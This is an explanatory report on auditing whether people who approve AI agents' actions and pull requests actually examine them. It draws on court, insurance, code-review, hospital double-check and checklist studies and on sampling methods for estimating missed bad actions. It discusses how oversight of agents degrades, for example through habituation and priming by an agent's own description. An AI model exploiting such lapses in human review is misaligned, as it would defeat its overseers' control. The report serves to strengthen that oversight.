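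The median refusal in Utah took 6 minutes 54 seconds, much longer than the median approval. Judges may have expected to approve and stopped reviewing early if nothing looked wrong. In theory, refusing could be faster, since one missing element is enough to reject an application, while an approval requires all of them. However, judges had to give a reason when they refused, and the recorded time included this step. The same problem arises with agents if the reviewer adds a comment when refusing an action, so comparing refusal and approval times requires a separate timestamp for when the reviewer starts typing.

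### Decisions without opening the file

In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. According to former employees, an algorithm flagged claims in which the diagnosis didn't match the test or treatment, and doctors signed off on the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. In effect, the doctors were approving the algorithm's proposals to deny, and one former Cigna doctor said that signing off on 50 took ten seconds.

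Cigna said it was "incorrect" that the process lets its doctors reject claims without examining them. It said the system was meant to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, but declined to give further details.

If the former employees are right, the 1.2 seconds is the time spent on a batch divided by the number of claims in it, not the time a doctor spent looking at each claim. Workload totals are enough to show that the doctors could not have examined the files, even without individual timestamps. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked on nothing else for eight hours a day over 40 working days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. Any organisation that knows how many requests a reviewer decided and how many hours they worked can do the same calculation for an approval queue. The result is the maximum average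 viewing time per request, as long as the reviewer handles one request at a time.

The speed doesn't show that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, the doctor who led the work of developing the system at Cigna, said it simply identified claims that the company had a right to deny, and a good algorithm could be right about most of them. In one case, an independent reviewer overturned Cigna's refusal to pay for a $350 blood test. But Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so successful appeals could reveal only a small share of any errors.

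Short decision times may also reflect what the employer expects. Cigna's internal dashboards listed a "handle time" of four minutes for deciding whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance, according to an article carried by PNHP, an organisation of American doctors. Some of the company's medical directors objected that they couldn't do a good job in that time. A reviewer who approves an agent's actions too quickly may be working to a quota, in which case replacing that person would change little.

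### What scrolling and eye movements add

Interaction records can show what the reviewer had on screen. Suppose an agent proposes a 400-line change, and the window displays 40 lines at a time. If the reviewer approves without scrolling, 90% of the change never appeared in that window. Like a reading floor, a scrolling record can rule out a full examination, but it doesn't require assuming a reading speed. A log of which files the reviewer opened can be even simpler to interpret. Such a log would have settled whether Cigna's doctors looked at patient records.

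Such a log needs to cover everywhere the reviewer might look. Developers often read a diff (a display of the lines that a change adds and removes) in their own editor, and the approval window would then record no scrolling. Scrolling to the bottom is also weak evidence of reading. If the Yes button only becomes active at the end of the text, people will learn to scroll straight there.

Eye-tracking can show which parts of the screen a reviewer looked at. The eyes move across a text in jumps and take in information during the pauses. Brysbaert cites rough estimates that people see seven or eight letters clearly in each pause and make four or five pauses per second. In two seconds, a reviewer could therefore see about 55 to 80 letters clearly. A tester could use an eye-tracker to check whether these included the server name in an upload command or only the friendly description above it.

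A reviewer who never looked at the server's name could hardly have objected to it, and even one who looked at it for a full second may not have known it was the wrong server. Eye-tracking also requires special equipment or a camera pointed at the reviewer's face, which intrudes on their privacy, so it is probably better suited to testing prompt designs with volunteers than to everyday monitoring.

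### Can experts be both fast and right?

Experts can approve some actions quickly without being careless, because they don't need to read everything. A developer who has approved the same test command 50 times can recognise it in under a second, and making them look at it for longer wouldn't improve the decision.

The Utah data partly support this objection. Each additional year on the bench was associated with about 13 seconds less per warrant, and former criminal defence lawyers were more than two minutes faster than other judges, perhaps because they knew what a defective warrant looks like. But the longer-serving judges may also have become used to approving. Judges with a law degree took over five minutes longer than those without one, which suggests that expertise does not always save time, although few judges lacked a degree and the result was only weakly significant. None of these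 comparisons measured whether the decisions were correct.

De Figueiredo and colleagues cite research showing that people read faster when they know the subject, but that comprehension falls as speed rises, even when people are only skimming. Recognition is least reliable when a bad action looks much like a good one. A developer who is used to approving `git push origin main`, which uploads work to a shared server, might overlook `git push --force origin main`, which can overwrite other people's work. The second command takes hardly any longer to read, so checking for a minimum reading time would not expose the mistake.

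Studies of rapid guessing directly link speed to poor accuracy, but in people with little reason to care about the result. They show that answers given in less than a certain time are worthless in that setting, not that a skilled reviewer needs the same time. Determining whether a fast reviewer is also accurate requires measuring their detection and false-alarm rates along with their viewing times. A developer who rejects nine out of ten dangerous commands within three seconds, while rejecting few harmless ones, has shown that three seconds are enough for commands of that kind.

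Easy requests get quick, correct answers and difficult ones get slow answers that are more often wrong, so comparing the accuracy of fast and slow decisions could make haste appear to improve accuracy. A fairer experiment would give reviewers similar requests and keep the Yes button inactive for the first ten seconds on a random half of them. If reviewers caught more bad actions with the delay, without refusing more acceptable ones, their usual speed was reducing their accuracy. If the delay changed nothing, a high detection rate would show that reviewers were already taking enough time, and a low one that they spent the ten seconds waiting for the button.

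## What does code review show about scrutiny over time?

A decision time describes a single decision. To tell whether a reviewer has become less careful, you need records of the same person's decisions over months. GitHub, a website where developers share and work on code, has public records of this kind.

A developer or an agent proposes a change to a project by opening a pull request, which shows the lines the change would add and remove. A reviewer can approve it, request changes, or comment without doing either, and can also attach comments to particular lines. The reviewer may submit another review after the author revises the code, so a pull request can have several reviews. If the project accepts the change, someone merges it into the main version of the code.

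Reviewing a pull request takes longer than answering a permission prompt, and mistakes are easier to undo. The reviewer may take hours, and the project can usually reverse a bad merge with another change, called a revert. But in both cases, an approval may not mean that the person carefully checked what they approved.

### 400 reviewers over seven months

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, examined whether people become more lenient towards agents' code as they review more of it. They studied the 400 people who had reviewed at least ten pull requests in AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests by agents such as GitHub Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. These people submitted 11,429 reviews between January and July 2025, with a median of 17 each.

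The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, a change too consistent across reviewers to be explained by chance. But only 52% of the 400 reviewers approved more often in the late half, while 28% approved less often and 20% didn't change. Only five reviewers approved every time.

The researchers also divided the reviews into ten groups according to how much experience the reviewer had with agents' code at that point. The first and last groups differ more than the two halves do. (The comment-only shares below are what remains after subtracting the other two outcomes.)

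| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words of comment per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

The figures for the last tenth may exaggerate the change. The method can be read as grouping reviews by how many the reviewer had already done, which would leave only the busiest reviewers in the last group, and they may have been more lenient from the start. The comparison of halves avoids this problem because it compares each reviewer with themselves. The paper also reports that change requests fell from 11.2% to 5.6% between the halves, but those are the values for the first and last tenths. Averaging the tenths within each half suggests a smaller fall, from about 8.9% to 6.7%.

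Most of the reviews that weren't approvals were only comments, so an approval rate of 30% doesn't mean that reviewers rejected the other 70%. The rate also depends on how many rounds a pull request needs. A reviewer who comments twice and then approves has an approval rate of 33%. If the agent gets the code right after one comment, the rate is 50%, even though the reviewer applied the same standard.

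### Trust, workload or habit?

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that agents' code deserves more trust. A growing backlog may have pushed them towards approving. Or they may have become habituated, inspecting less because earlier approvals caused no trouble. The researchers favour habituation and think workload makes it worse.

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, the researchers collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved agents' code less often than people's (30.7% of reviews versus 37.8%). By June, the rate for people's code had fallen to 29.1%, about ten points below the rate for agents' code. General leniency is therefore an unlikely explanation. The result is also evidence against workload as the main cause, since reviewers who are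 short of time would probably hurry through people's code too. But it doesn't show whether reviewers became habituated or the agents' code improved, because either change could raise approvals for agents alone, and all four main agents received updates in 2025.

Yu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each reviewer who had approved some changes and not others, and found that the reviewer's experience mattered more to approvals than the date. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. However, the effects of experience and date are hard to separate, because a person's review count rises over time and a typical reviewer had only 17 reviews.

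Experience can also raise approvals without any loss of scrutiny. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) says that the people who run a project assign tasks to Copilot, which then writes the code and opens the pull request, so the reviewer may be the person who assigned the task. Someone who has done this 50 times probably knows which tasks Copilot handles well and how to describe them, so Copilot's later pull requests for them should be better. Copilot's reviewers did show the largest rise, 9.1 percentage points compared with 3.8 for Devin's, but the uncertainty is large enough that the true figures could be the same.

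Some of the reviewers may also have started out too strict. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, found that most initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones. If that distrust was excessive, part of the rise in approvals is a correction.

### What a missing comment means

The main argument for habituation is that reviewers commented less as they approved more. Inline comments per review fell by 22%, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most tended to have the largest drops in comments. Yu and colleagues reason that reviewers who had merely come to trust the agents would approve more often but inspect just as deeply.

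This argument is weak because comments record the problems a reviewer raised, not how closely they looked. A reviewer who reads every line of a flawless change has no problems to raise. Approvals also presumably carry fewer comments than other reviews, so a rise in approvals lowers the overall average. If approvals never had inline comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4 throughout, the rise in approvals alone would reduce the overall average from 1.01 to 0.81, which is almost the entire observed fall. Some approvals do have comments, so the effect is probably smaller. Tracking the average separately for approvals and change requests would show how much of the fall remains.

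Many human comments on agents' code are instructions to an AI agent rather than criticism. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) also used AIDev and sorted human review comments by their wording. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, 26% of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's. Agents that need fewer instructions would therefore attract fewer comments, however carefully people read the code. The remaining comments include "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"), so they aren't all evaluation either.

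Yu and colleagues also cite latency, the time from the opening of a pull request to the submission of a review. Median latency rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. They infer that reviewers left pull requests waiting for longer but spent less time inspecting them. But latency doesn't support this inference, because it combines waiting time with viewing time and includes any time the agent spent revising the code before a second or third review.

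The rise in approvals is well established, but habituation is only a plausible explanation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality, so they can't rule out that the later approvals were correct. They recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too many of the agents' pull requests. Random rotation would also help identify the cause. If the agents had improved, newcomers and veterans would both approve more than newcomers did six months earlier. If veterans had become habituated, they would approve bad changes that newcomers caught.

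### More comments, fewer reviews

Other studies of agents' pull requests have mixed results. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster on average, but pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments than people's did. The extra rounds and comments could be closer examination or more instructions to the agent.

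*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically less likely to have a formal review by a second person, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for it. Human comments per thousand lines of code also declined. Reviewers may have been paying less attention, or AI tools may have used more lines to do the same job.

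Duma and colleagues found no sign of review on 61% of 33,596 pull requests made by AI agents, and another 23% had reviews only from AI agents. A maintainer may still have read the code and merged it without leaving a comment. *On Autopilot?* (2026) likewise found that most pull requests made by a person working with AI were closed without any explicit review.

These gaps also limit Yu and colleagues' study, because their data contain only submitted reviews. If a tired reviewer stops submitting reviews and merges whatever arrives, that reviewer disappears from the data, and the change isn't visible in the approval rate. The study could therefore understate a loss of scrutiny as easily as overstate it.

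### Do thorough reviews mean fewer defects?

Since comments are an uncertain sign of scrutiny, one could instead check which features of a review go with fewer defects in the finished software. Researchers were studying this long before agents wrote code. *The Impact of Human Factors on the Participation Decision of Reviewers* (2018) cites a 2014 study by McIntosh and colleagues, in which parts of a program that more often had low review participation had more defects after release. It also cites a 2015 study by Kononenko and colleagues that linked participation to the quality of the review process. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) describes research in which files that later proved defective had been checked faster and by fewer reviewers.

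Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020), in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?*, tested whether such findings hold up. They repeated a 2016 study by McIntosh and colleagues with its original data on Qt, a toolkit for building software, and then applied the same method to Google's Chrome browser. Their measures included:

- the number of rushed reviews, meaning those that went faster than 200 lines of code per hour
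- the number of changes that went in without any discussion
- the number of changes that only their own author had approved
- the usual length of the discussion, relative to the size of the change
- the number of people who reviewed each part of the program.

None of these review measures reliably explained how many defects appeared after release. Their apparent effects varied from one release to the next and depended on which other variables the researchers included. Models without review measures fitted the data as well or better. The strongest predictors were the number of earlier defects, the size of the component and who had written the code. Krutauz and colleagues discussed the result with McIntosh, who agreed that review measures were unlikely to explain more than traditional measures.

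The older associations may partly reflect differences between files. For example, changes without discussion tended to be in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more. Someone who compared only discussion and later defects would conclude that reviewers missed the defects because they hadn't discussed the changes.

Review may still be useful. The researchers counted defects for whole directories of code, so other influences on a directory could easily hide the effect of a careful reviewer. But an organisation can't take a high number of comments or reviewers as proof that its reviewers catch bad changes.

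Applying the threshold of 200 lines per hour also requires knowing how long the reviewer viewed the change, which the usual records of code review don't contain. At that rate a 60-line change should take 18 minutes, but if review time is measured from the upload, a change that waits overnight can't count as rushed, however briefly the reviewer looked at it.

### When a company doubled its output

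In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

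The number of reviewers grew much more slowly than the number of pull requests, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviews in which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%. Approvals without comment stayed at about 50% of pull requests, so the number per reviewer roughly doubled.

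Reviewers at this company therefore already approved half of all pull requests without comment before AI wrote most of its code, so their silence is poor evidence of habituation. The share of pull requests with no human review changed more clearly, rising from 11% to nearly a third by the end, partly because the company chose to send some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

Reviewers don't seem to have treated AI-authored code more leniently than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled as AI-authored after the announcement received about 9% more human comments, were no less likely to have a human review, and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the end. But this comparison can't detect a decline in scrutiny that affects all code equally.

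Despite the thinner review, reverts didn't become a larger share of pull requests. Authors also didn't open bug fixes soon after an AI-authored pull request more often than expected from how busy they were. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that both measures miss many defects.

The revert rate could have looked flat even if human reviewers were catching fewer defects. Suppose 1% of changes contain a defect bad enough to need a revert, and human reviewers catch half of those in the changes they review. If they review 89% of changes, 0.56% of all changes would get through with such a defect. If they review 68%, 0.66% would, or about one more per 1,000 changes. A slight improvement in the code or the automated reviews would hide that difference. The revert rate also excludes defects nobody has noticed yet, such as hidden security flaws.

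The merge rate is no better a measure of scrutiny. It fell from 91% to 85%, so the share of pull requests left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%, though He and colleagues describe the rate as essentially flat. Reviewers may have rejected more pull requests, or developers may have abandoned more of their agents' attempts. And a high merge rate may only mean that review had become easier to pass.

### Putting known defects in front of reviewers

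Experiments with planted defects avoid much of this uncertainty because the researcher knows what the reviewer should find. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 problems in 12 small programs and analysed 72 reviews by 29 developers, nearly all working professionals. The problems ranged from duplicated code to logic errors, such as converting a number to base 8 instead of base 16. The developers worked unaided in a third of the reviews, started from a GPT-4 review in another third, and in the rest received a list of all the planted problems, which they believed an AI had written.

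Developers working on their own found a median of 50% of the planted problems. With GPT-4's review they also found 50%, although the review had already pointed out 42% of the problems on average. They tended to focus on the places it mentioned and found hardly anything else. The review didn't save them time or make them more confident. Tufano and colleagues therefore suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have written their own. This order could matter a lot at a company where most pull requests receive an AI review. Newer models probably find more problems than GPT-4 did, but reviewers who follow them closely would still tend to miss the problems the models miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) still cites the experiment as a reason not to trust automated reviews too much.

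The 50% is the share of problems that reviewers noticed, and most of the problems made the code harder to maintain rather than dangerous. The reviewers didn't have to approve or reject anything. Every program contained at least one planted problem, so there were no clean programs from which to calculate a false-alarm rate. Defects were also far more common than in most real queues, and people tend to miss more when targets are rare. But a maintainer who knows the code well might do better than these developers did with unfamiliar programs. The result shows that experienced people can examine code seriously and still miss half of its defects, so a missed defect isn't proof of rubber-stamping.

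*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. They looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for the more complex parts, but the length of their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the code but didn't score whether anyone found them, so it is unclear whether the extra time improved detection. The sessions lasted only about an hour, too short for the kind of habituation that Yu and colleagues suspect.

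Researchers could test habituation better by giving the same reviewers comparable planted defects when they start reviewing an agent's code and again months later. To reliably detect a fall in the detection rate from 50% to 40%, they would need about 390 decisions on planted defects in each period, or roughly one per person with 400 reviewers. The reviewers would have to agree to this in advance, since people objected when researchers covertly sent bad patches to Linux maintainers. Researchers would also need to include clean changes to distinguish a greater readiness to approve from a fall in d'.

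## How can one tell whether the required checks were actually carried out?

Code review records show the reviewer's verdict and comments, but not what the reviewer did before giving them. Finding that out requires observing reviewers at work, as in an observational audit. The auditor lists the steps of a proper check, watches or records a sample of real work, notes which steps people carry out, and compares the result with what they signed for.

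Much of the experience with such audits comes from hospitals, where staff sign for the same safety checks many times a day. The work is very different from supervising an agent, but it is similarly easy to sign without checking, because signing takes a second and the check can take several minutes.

### Two signatures on 99% of doses

Many children's hospitals require a second nurse to check a medicine before the child receives it. Alsulami (2013), in *Medication errors in children*, observed nurses at a children's hospital in Derby, England, as they gave 2,000 doses. The audit form had 11 steps for every medicine and four more for intravenous ones. These are five of the 11:

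| Step | Share of doses for which both nurses did it |
|---|---|
| Sign the medication record | 99% |
| Check the measured dose | 99% |
| Check the patient's identity | 96% |
| Be present when the child takes the medicine | 83% |
| Calculate the dose independently | 30% |

Both nurses signed for 1,987 doses but independently calculated only 591, so at least 1,396 doses had two signatures without two calculations. By the same subtraction, at least 320 had two signatures although at least one nurse was absent when the child took the medicine.

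The 88% average for the 11 steps hides the result for the calculation. Nurses who carefully measure a wrongly calculated dose still give the wrong dose, so the other steps can't make up for this one. An audit should therefore report each step separately.

A missing step doesn't necessarily mean the nurses were careless. Many of the nurses Alsulami later surveyed didn't know enough about the double-checking process or the hospital's policy.

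### When the second person already knows the answer

In an independent check, the second person works from the original order and reaches a conclusion before hearing the first person's. In a primed check, the first person has already given part of the answer, for example by naming the drug or the dose. The second person then expects that answer and may see it even if it isn't there.

*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a 2026 systematic review, cites observations from a children's hospital in Sydney, where observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of these. Nurses double-checked most of them, but did an independent check for only 36 doses (1.0%). They did a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%) and an incomplete check or none for 231 (6.5%). The share of independent checks is much lower than the 30% in Derby, partly because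 the Sydney observers required every step they could see to be independent, while the Derby figure covers only the calculation.

The primed checks seem to have done little to reduce errors. Where the hospital required a double-check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses when nurses did one and 71 when they didn't. These rates are high partly because errors included any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy. After adjustment for differences between patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the data are consistent with anything from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a moderate benefit is still possible. The 36 independent checks were too few to show whether independence helps.

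The results were better when nurses double-checked by choice. They did so for 416 of 1,577 doses, which had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 per 100 for the rest. Perhaps they asked a colleague when they were unsure, and the colleague then checked properly. But nurses who ask for a check that isn't required may also be more careful in general.

Priming saves time, and *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, a study based on observing and interviewing hospital staff, found that primed checks had emerged as a way to get the two required signatures. Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and some thought a second check was unnecessary for a familiar medicine and patient. One asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. A developer could likewise question why they should review an agent's command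 again when they approved the same one yesterday.

Simulations with 82 nurses from two children's hospitals offer more direct evidence on independence. The nurses gave medicines with planted errors, sometimes checking alone and sometimes with an independent second check. They caught 66% of the errors alone and 78% with the second check. All of the gain came from nurses with at least five years' experience, who improved from 63% to 83%. Less experienced nurses caught 73% alone and 67% with a second check, a difference that could be due to chance. They were also worse at finding errors when they knew that a colleague would check after them.

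Similarly, according to *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, people who monitored an automated chemical plant in pairs verified fewer of its decisions than people who worked alone. In one experiment, pairs together did not verify a significantly larger share than one person did. A company that requires two people to approve an agent's action therefore can't assume it gets twice the checking.

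The design of approval prompts often primes reviewers, because the agent that proposes an action also describes it. A reviewer who sees "Remove old test accounts" above a database command already has an answer in mind before reading the command. GPT-4's review similarly primed the developers in Tufano and colleagues' experiment, who looked mainly where it pointed.

Comparing the agent's description with its command can expose a contradiction, but the agent wrote both, so an independent check requires something it didn't write, such as the user's original instruction or the database's settings. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* recommends that the second nurse checking a medicine compare the prepared dose with the original order before looking at the first nurse's verification. An approval tool could likewise hide the agent's description until the reviewer has noted what the command would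 change. However, some reviewers would understand less at first, because a good description helps people understand an unfamiliar command.

### A surgical checklist on video

The World Health Organization introduced its Surgical Safety Checklist in 2008. The surgical team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, compared videos of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the electronic records of the same operations. The hospital's version has 28 items, which a nurse ticks off on a screen. According to the records, staff completed 89% of the items on average, but the videos showed that they completed 47%.

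| Item | Completed on video | Completed in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the patient's identity (before the anaesthetic) | 100% | 87% |
| Introduce the team | 7% | 96% |
| Confirm the patient's position | 0% | 96% |
| Count needles, instruments and sponges | 42% | 100% |

(The last row covers only operations with a final check: 36 on video and 42 in the records.)

Møller and colleagues counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so the gap doesn't mean that staff skipped half of their safety work. Staff counted the instruments and sponges in every operation, but often too early. They also checked the anaesthesia machine without announcing it, and this counted as not done. Whether a silent check should count depends on its purpose. It may be enough to find a faulty machine, but it doesn't inform the rest of the team.

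Nurses recorded a final check for 42 operations, although the team held one in only 36. They ticked five items, including the risk of heavy blood loss and the display of essential scans, in the same 31 operations and in none of the other 14, which suggests that they ticked the five as a block. On video, staff mentioned the blood loss risk in two operations and the scans in one. An organisation could look for the same pattern in its approval forms without filming anyone, since boxes that reviewers always tick together probably don't represent separate checks.

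The problem also occurs outside Copenhagen. For *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists* (2014), Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists and concluded that staff often recorded the checklist as complete when it was not.

Inaccurate records also make it hard to tell whether a safeguard works. Møller and colleagues discuss a study by Urbach and colleagues of 101 Ontario hospitals, which reported using the checklist 98% of the time but saw no effect on deaths or complications. Critics objected that such self-reports often exaggerate compliance. If these hospitals' reports did, we can learn little from the study about what the checklist achieves when people use it properly. A company whose approval checklist fails to reduce incidents would face the same uncertainty.

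### What changes when people know someone is watching

People often follow rules more closely when they know someone is watching, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect or observer effect. Hand hygiene in hospitals is good for measuring this effect because it is frequent and easy to see.

*Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* (Wu, Lee and colleagues, 2018) describes a study that used two groups of observers at a hospital in Taiwan. One group, mostly nurses, watched openly. The other, mostly medical students, watched covertly during their normal rounds and used a short code to memorise what they saw. The researchers matched 3,047 pairs of observations by department, occupation, place and time. Staff cleaned their hands on 78% of the required occasions when observed openly and 55% when observed covertly.

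The effect varied so much between groups that it reversed the ranking of nurses and doctors. Nurses did much better than doctors under open observation (84% versus 68%) but slightly worse under covert observation (54% versus 57%). In outpatient clinics, compliance fell from 65% under open observation to 24% under covert observation. A manager who used only the open observations would have sent the doctors for training and overlooked the nurses.

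Differences between the observers may explain part of the gap. Both groups had the same training, but the nurses who watched openly may have judged their colleagues generously, and the students who relied on memory may have missed some hand-cleaning. Still, electronic monitoring also suggests that being watched has a large effect. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* cites a recent study in which compliance was three times as high under direct observation as under automated monitoring.

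That review lists three conditions that influence the effect: frequent opportunities, low normal compliance and ease of complying. All three could apply to approval requests. A reviewer may get dozens a day, and someone who rarely opens the full command can easily open it while an auditor is in the room.

The Derby and Sydney nurses knew that someone was watching them, so the observation probably doesn't explain their low rates of independent checking. Their everyday rates may well be lower. An openly observed rate is best treated as an upper limit, as long as the observer can see the step being measured.

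Glowicz, Landon and colleagues (2023), in *Strategies to prevent healthcare-associated infections through hand hygiene*, advise hospitals not to use open observation to measure compliance rates in routine care, though they still recommend it for correcting mistakes on the spot. With covert observation, staff may recognise the observer, and observers may watch certain people, shifts or areas too often. To reduce the observer effect, the guidance suggests unannounced audits of 1 to 15 minutes by observers the staff don't know.

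Observation can also fall between open and covert. In *Evaluation of drug administration errors in a teaching hospital*, nurses in Paris agreed to let a pharmacist observe them and knew he or she was evaluating how they gave medicines, but their managers received a fuller explanation of the study's aims. The cameras in Copenhagen were not secret either, but they had been there for almost a year, which Møller and colleagues think probably weakened their effect.

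### Auditing a change to a production database

Suppose a developer asks an agent to delete old test accounts from a company's production database, the one its customers use. The agent writes a script and asks for approval to run it. A proper check might consist of the five steps below.

| Step | What a log can verify | What needs a screen recording or an observer |
|---|---|---|
| Open the full command | That the reviewer expanded it | Which lines were visible when they decided |
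| Confirm the target | The database name, if the reviewer has to type it | Whether they looked it up or copied it from the agent's description |
| Check the backup | That the reviewer opened the backup system, and whether the last backup succeeded | Whether they looked at the backup of the right database |
| Count the accounts the script would delete | That someone ran a counting query, and the result | Whether the reviewer compared the result with the number expected |
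| Compare the command with the user's instruction | That the reviewer opened the instruction | Whether they went back to it while reading the command |

An ordinary approval log, such as the one Claude Code exports, contains none of this evidence. It is spread across the approval tool, the backup system, the database and wherever the company keeps its instructions. An analyst has to match these records by person and time, and confirm that the reviewer actually took the actions recorded under their name. If the agent works through the developer's account, it may have run a counting query that is logged under the developer's name.

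The steps should be specific. In a simulation, chemotherapy nurses found more errors with step-by-step instructions than with general reminders. "Look up the database name in the connection settings and type it here" is therefore better than "Check the target", and the typed name is also evidence that an auditor can use.

The auditor would then sample requests at random and compare the recordings with the form. Suppose reviewers ticked "backup checked" for all 50 requests in the sample, but the recordings show them opening the backup system for only 30. The observed rate of checking is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 45% to 74%. That is enough to show that the ticks are unreliable, but not to rank individual reviewers. A reviewer may also have checked the backup on another screen or asked a colleague, so the auditor should ask about the other 20 requests before counting them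 as failures.

Logs can also show how much being recorded changes reviewers' behaviour, because they cover both recorded and unrecorded requests. If reviewers open the full command for 90% of recorded requests but only 50% of similar unrecorded ones, being recorded has probably made them more careful. The recordings are then likely to overstate how often reviewers carry out the steps that logs don't capture. If the two rates are about the same, the recordings are probably more representative.

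### When the steps and the outcome disagree

The reviewer in the example could complete every step in the table without understanding the request. They could open the script, type the right database name, see a successful backup and still overlook a condition that also selects real customers. The counting query might return 4,000 accounts, and the reviewer might not know that there should be only 400.

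People can also notice dangers without completing the required steps. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff simulated giving an opioid. They performed a median of only one of the seven items in the double-check, so a strict audit would have scored most of them very poorly. Yet they correctly identified or avoided a median of six of the eight planted errors and hazards. However, only 55% spotted a documented allergy and 60% a mismatch between the patient's wristband and the electronic record, both of which a systematic check should catch.

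An audit is therefore most informative about steps the reviewer needed in order to find a particular problem. If nobody opened the backup system or told the reviewer about the backup, the reviewer couldn't have known that it had failed. If the reviewer did open the backup system, the auditor still has to find out what the reviewer understood, for instance by asking them to predict what the script will do.

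## How many bad actions were approved? Estimating misses by second review

An audit of the steps reviewers took shows how they worked. A second review of actions they approved can show whether their decisions were right. If those actions are a random sample, the second review also gives an estimate of how many bad actions were approved in total.

### From a sample to a total

Suppose a company's reviewers approved 10,000 agent actions last quarter. The company picks 300 of them at random, and a qualified person decides for each one whether the reviewer should have refused it. If this second reviewer finds 6 bad actions, or 2%, the company can estimate that about 200 of the 10,000 were bad. With a sample this size, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 to 430.

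The second reviewer shouldn't know what the first one decided, but could guess it if the sample contained only approvals. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017), a paper on checking document searches in lawsuits, warns that people may overlook the few relevant documents in a pile that is almost entirely irrelevant, so it samples from the whole collection. The company could similarly mix 100 rejected actions in with the 300 approved ones and hide the decisions. Re-reviewing the rejections would also show how many were false alarms.

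Radiologists have used second reading for decades. In many European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, and a third reader or a panel settles disagreements. The second reading happens before the woman gets her result, so it can prevent misses as well as reveal them. A second review of an agent's action usually happens after the action has run, so it can only reveal misses, unless the company can still undo the action. Radiologists can also check their readings against later scans and biopsies, but for many agent actions there is never comparable evidence of whether the approval was right.

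### What a clean sample proves

Now suppose the second reviewer finds nothing wrong with any of the 300 approvals. If a share m of all approvals is bad, the chance that a random sample of n contains no bad ones is:

(1 − m)ⁿ

With m at 1% and n at 300, the chance of a clean sample is 4.9%, so a clean sample would be unlikely if more than 1% of approvals were bad. Setting the chance to 5% and solving for m gives approximately 3/n, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

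*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who reported no disasters in their keyhole operations. None of the published series it examined included a blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or even 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

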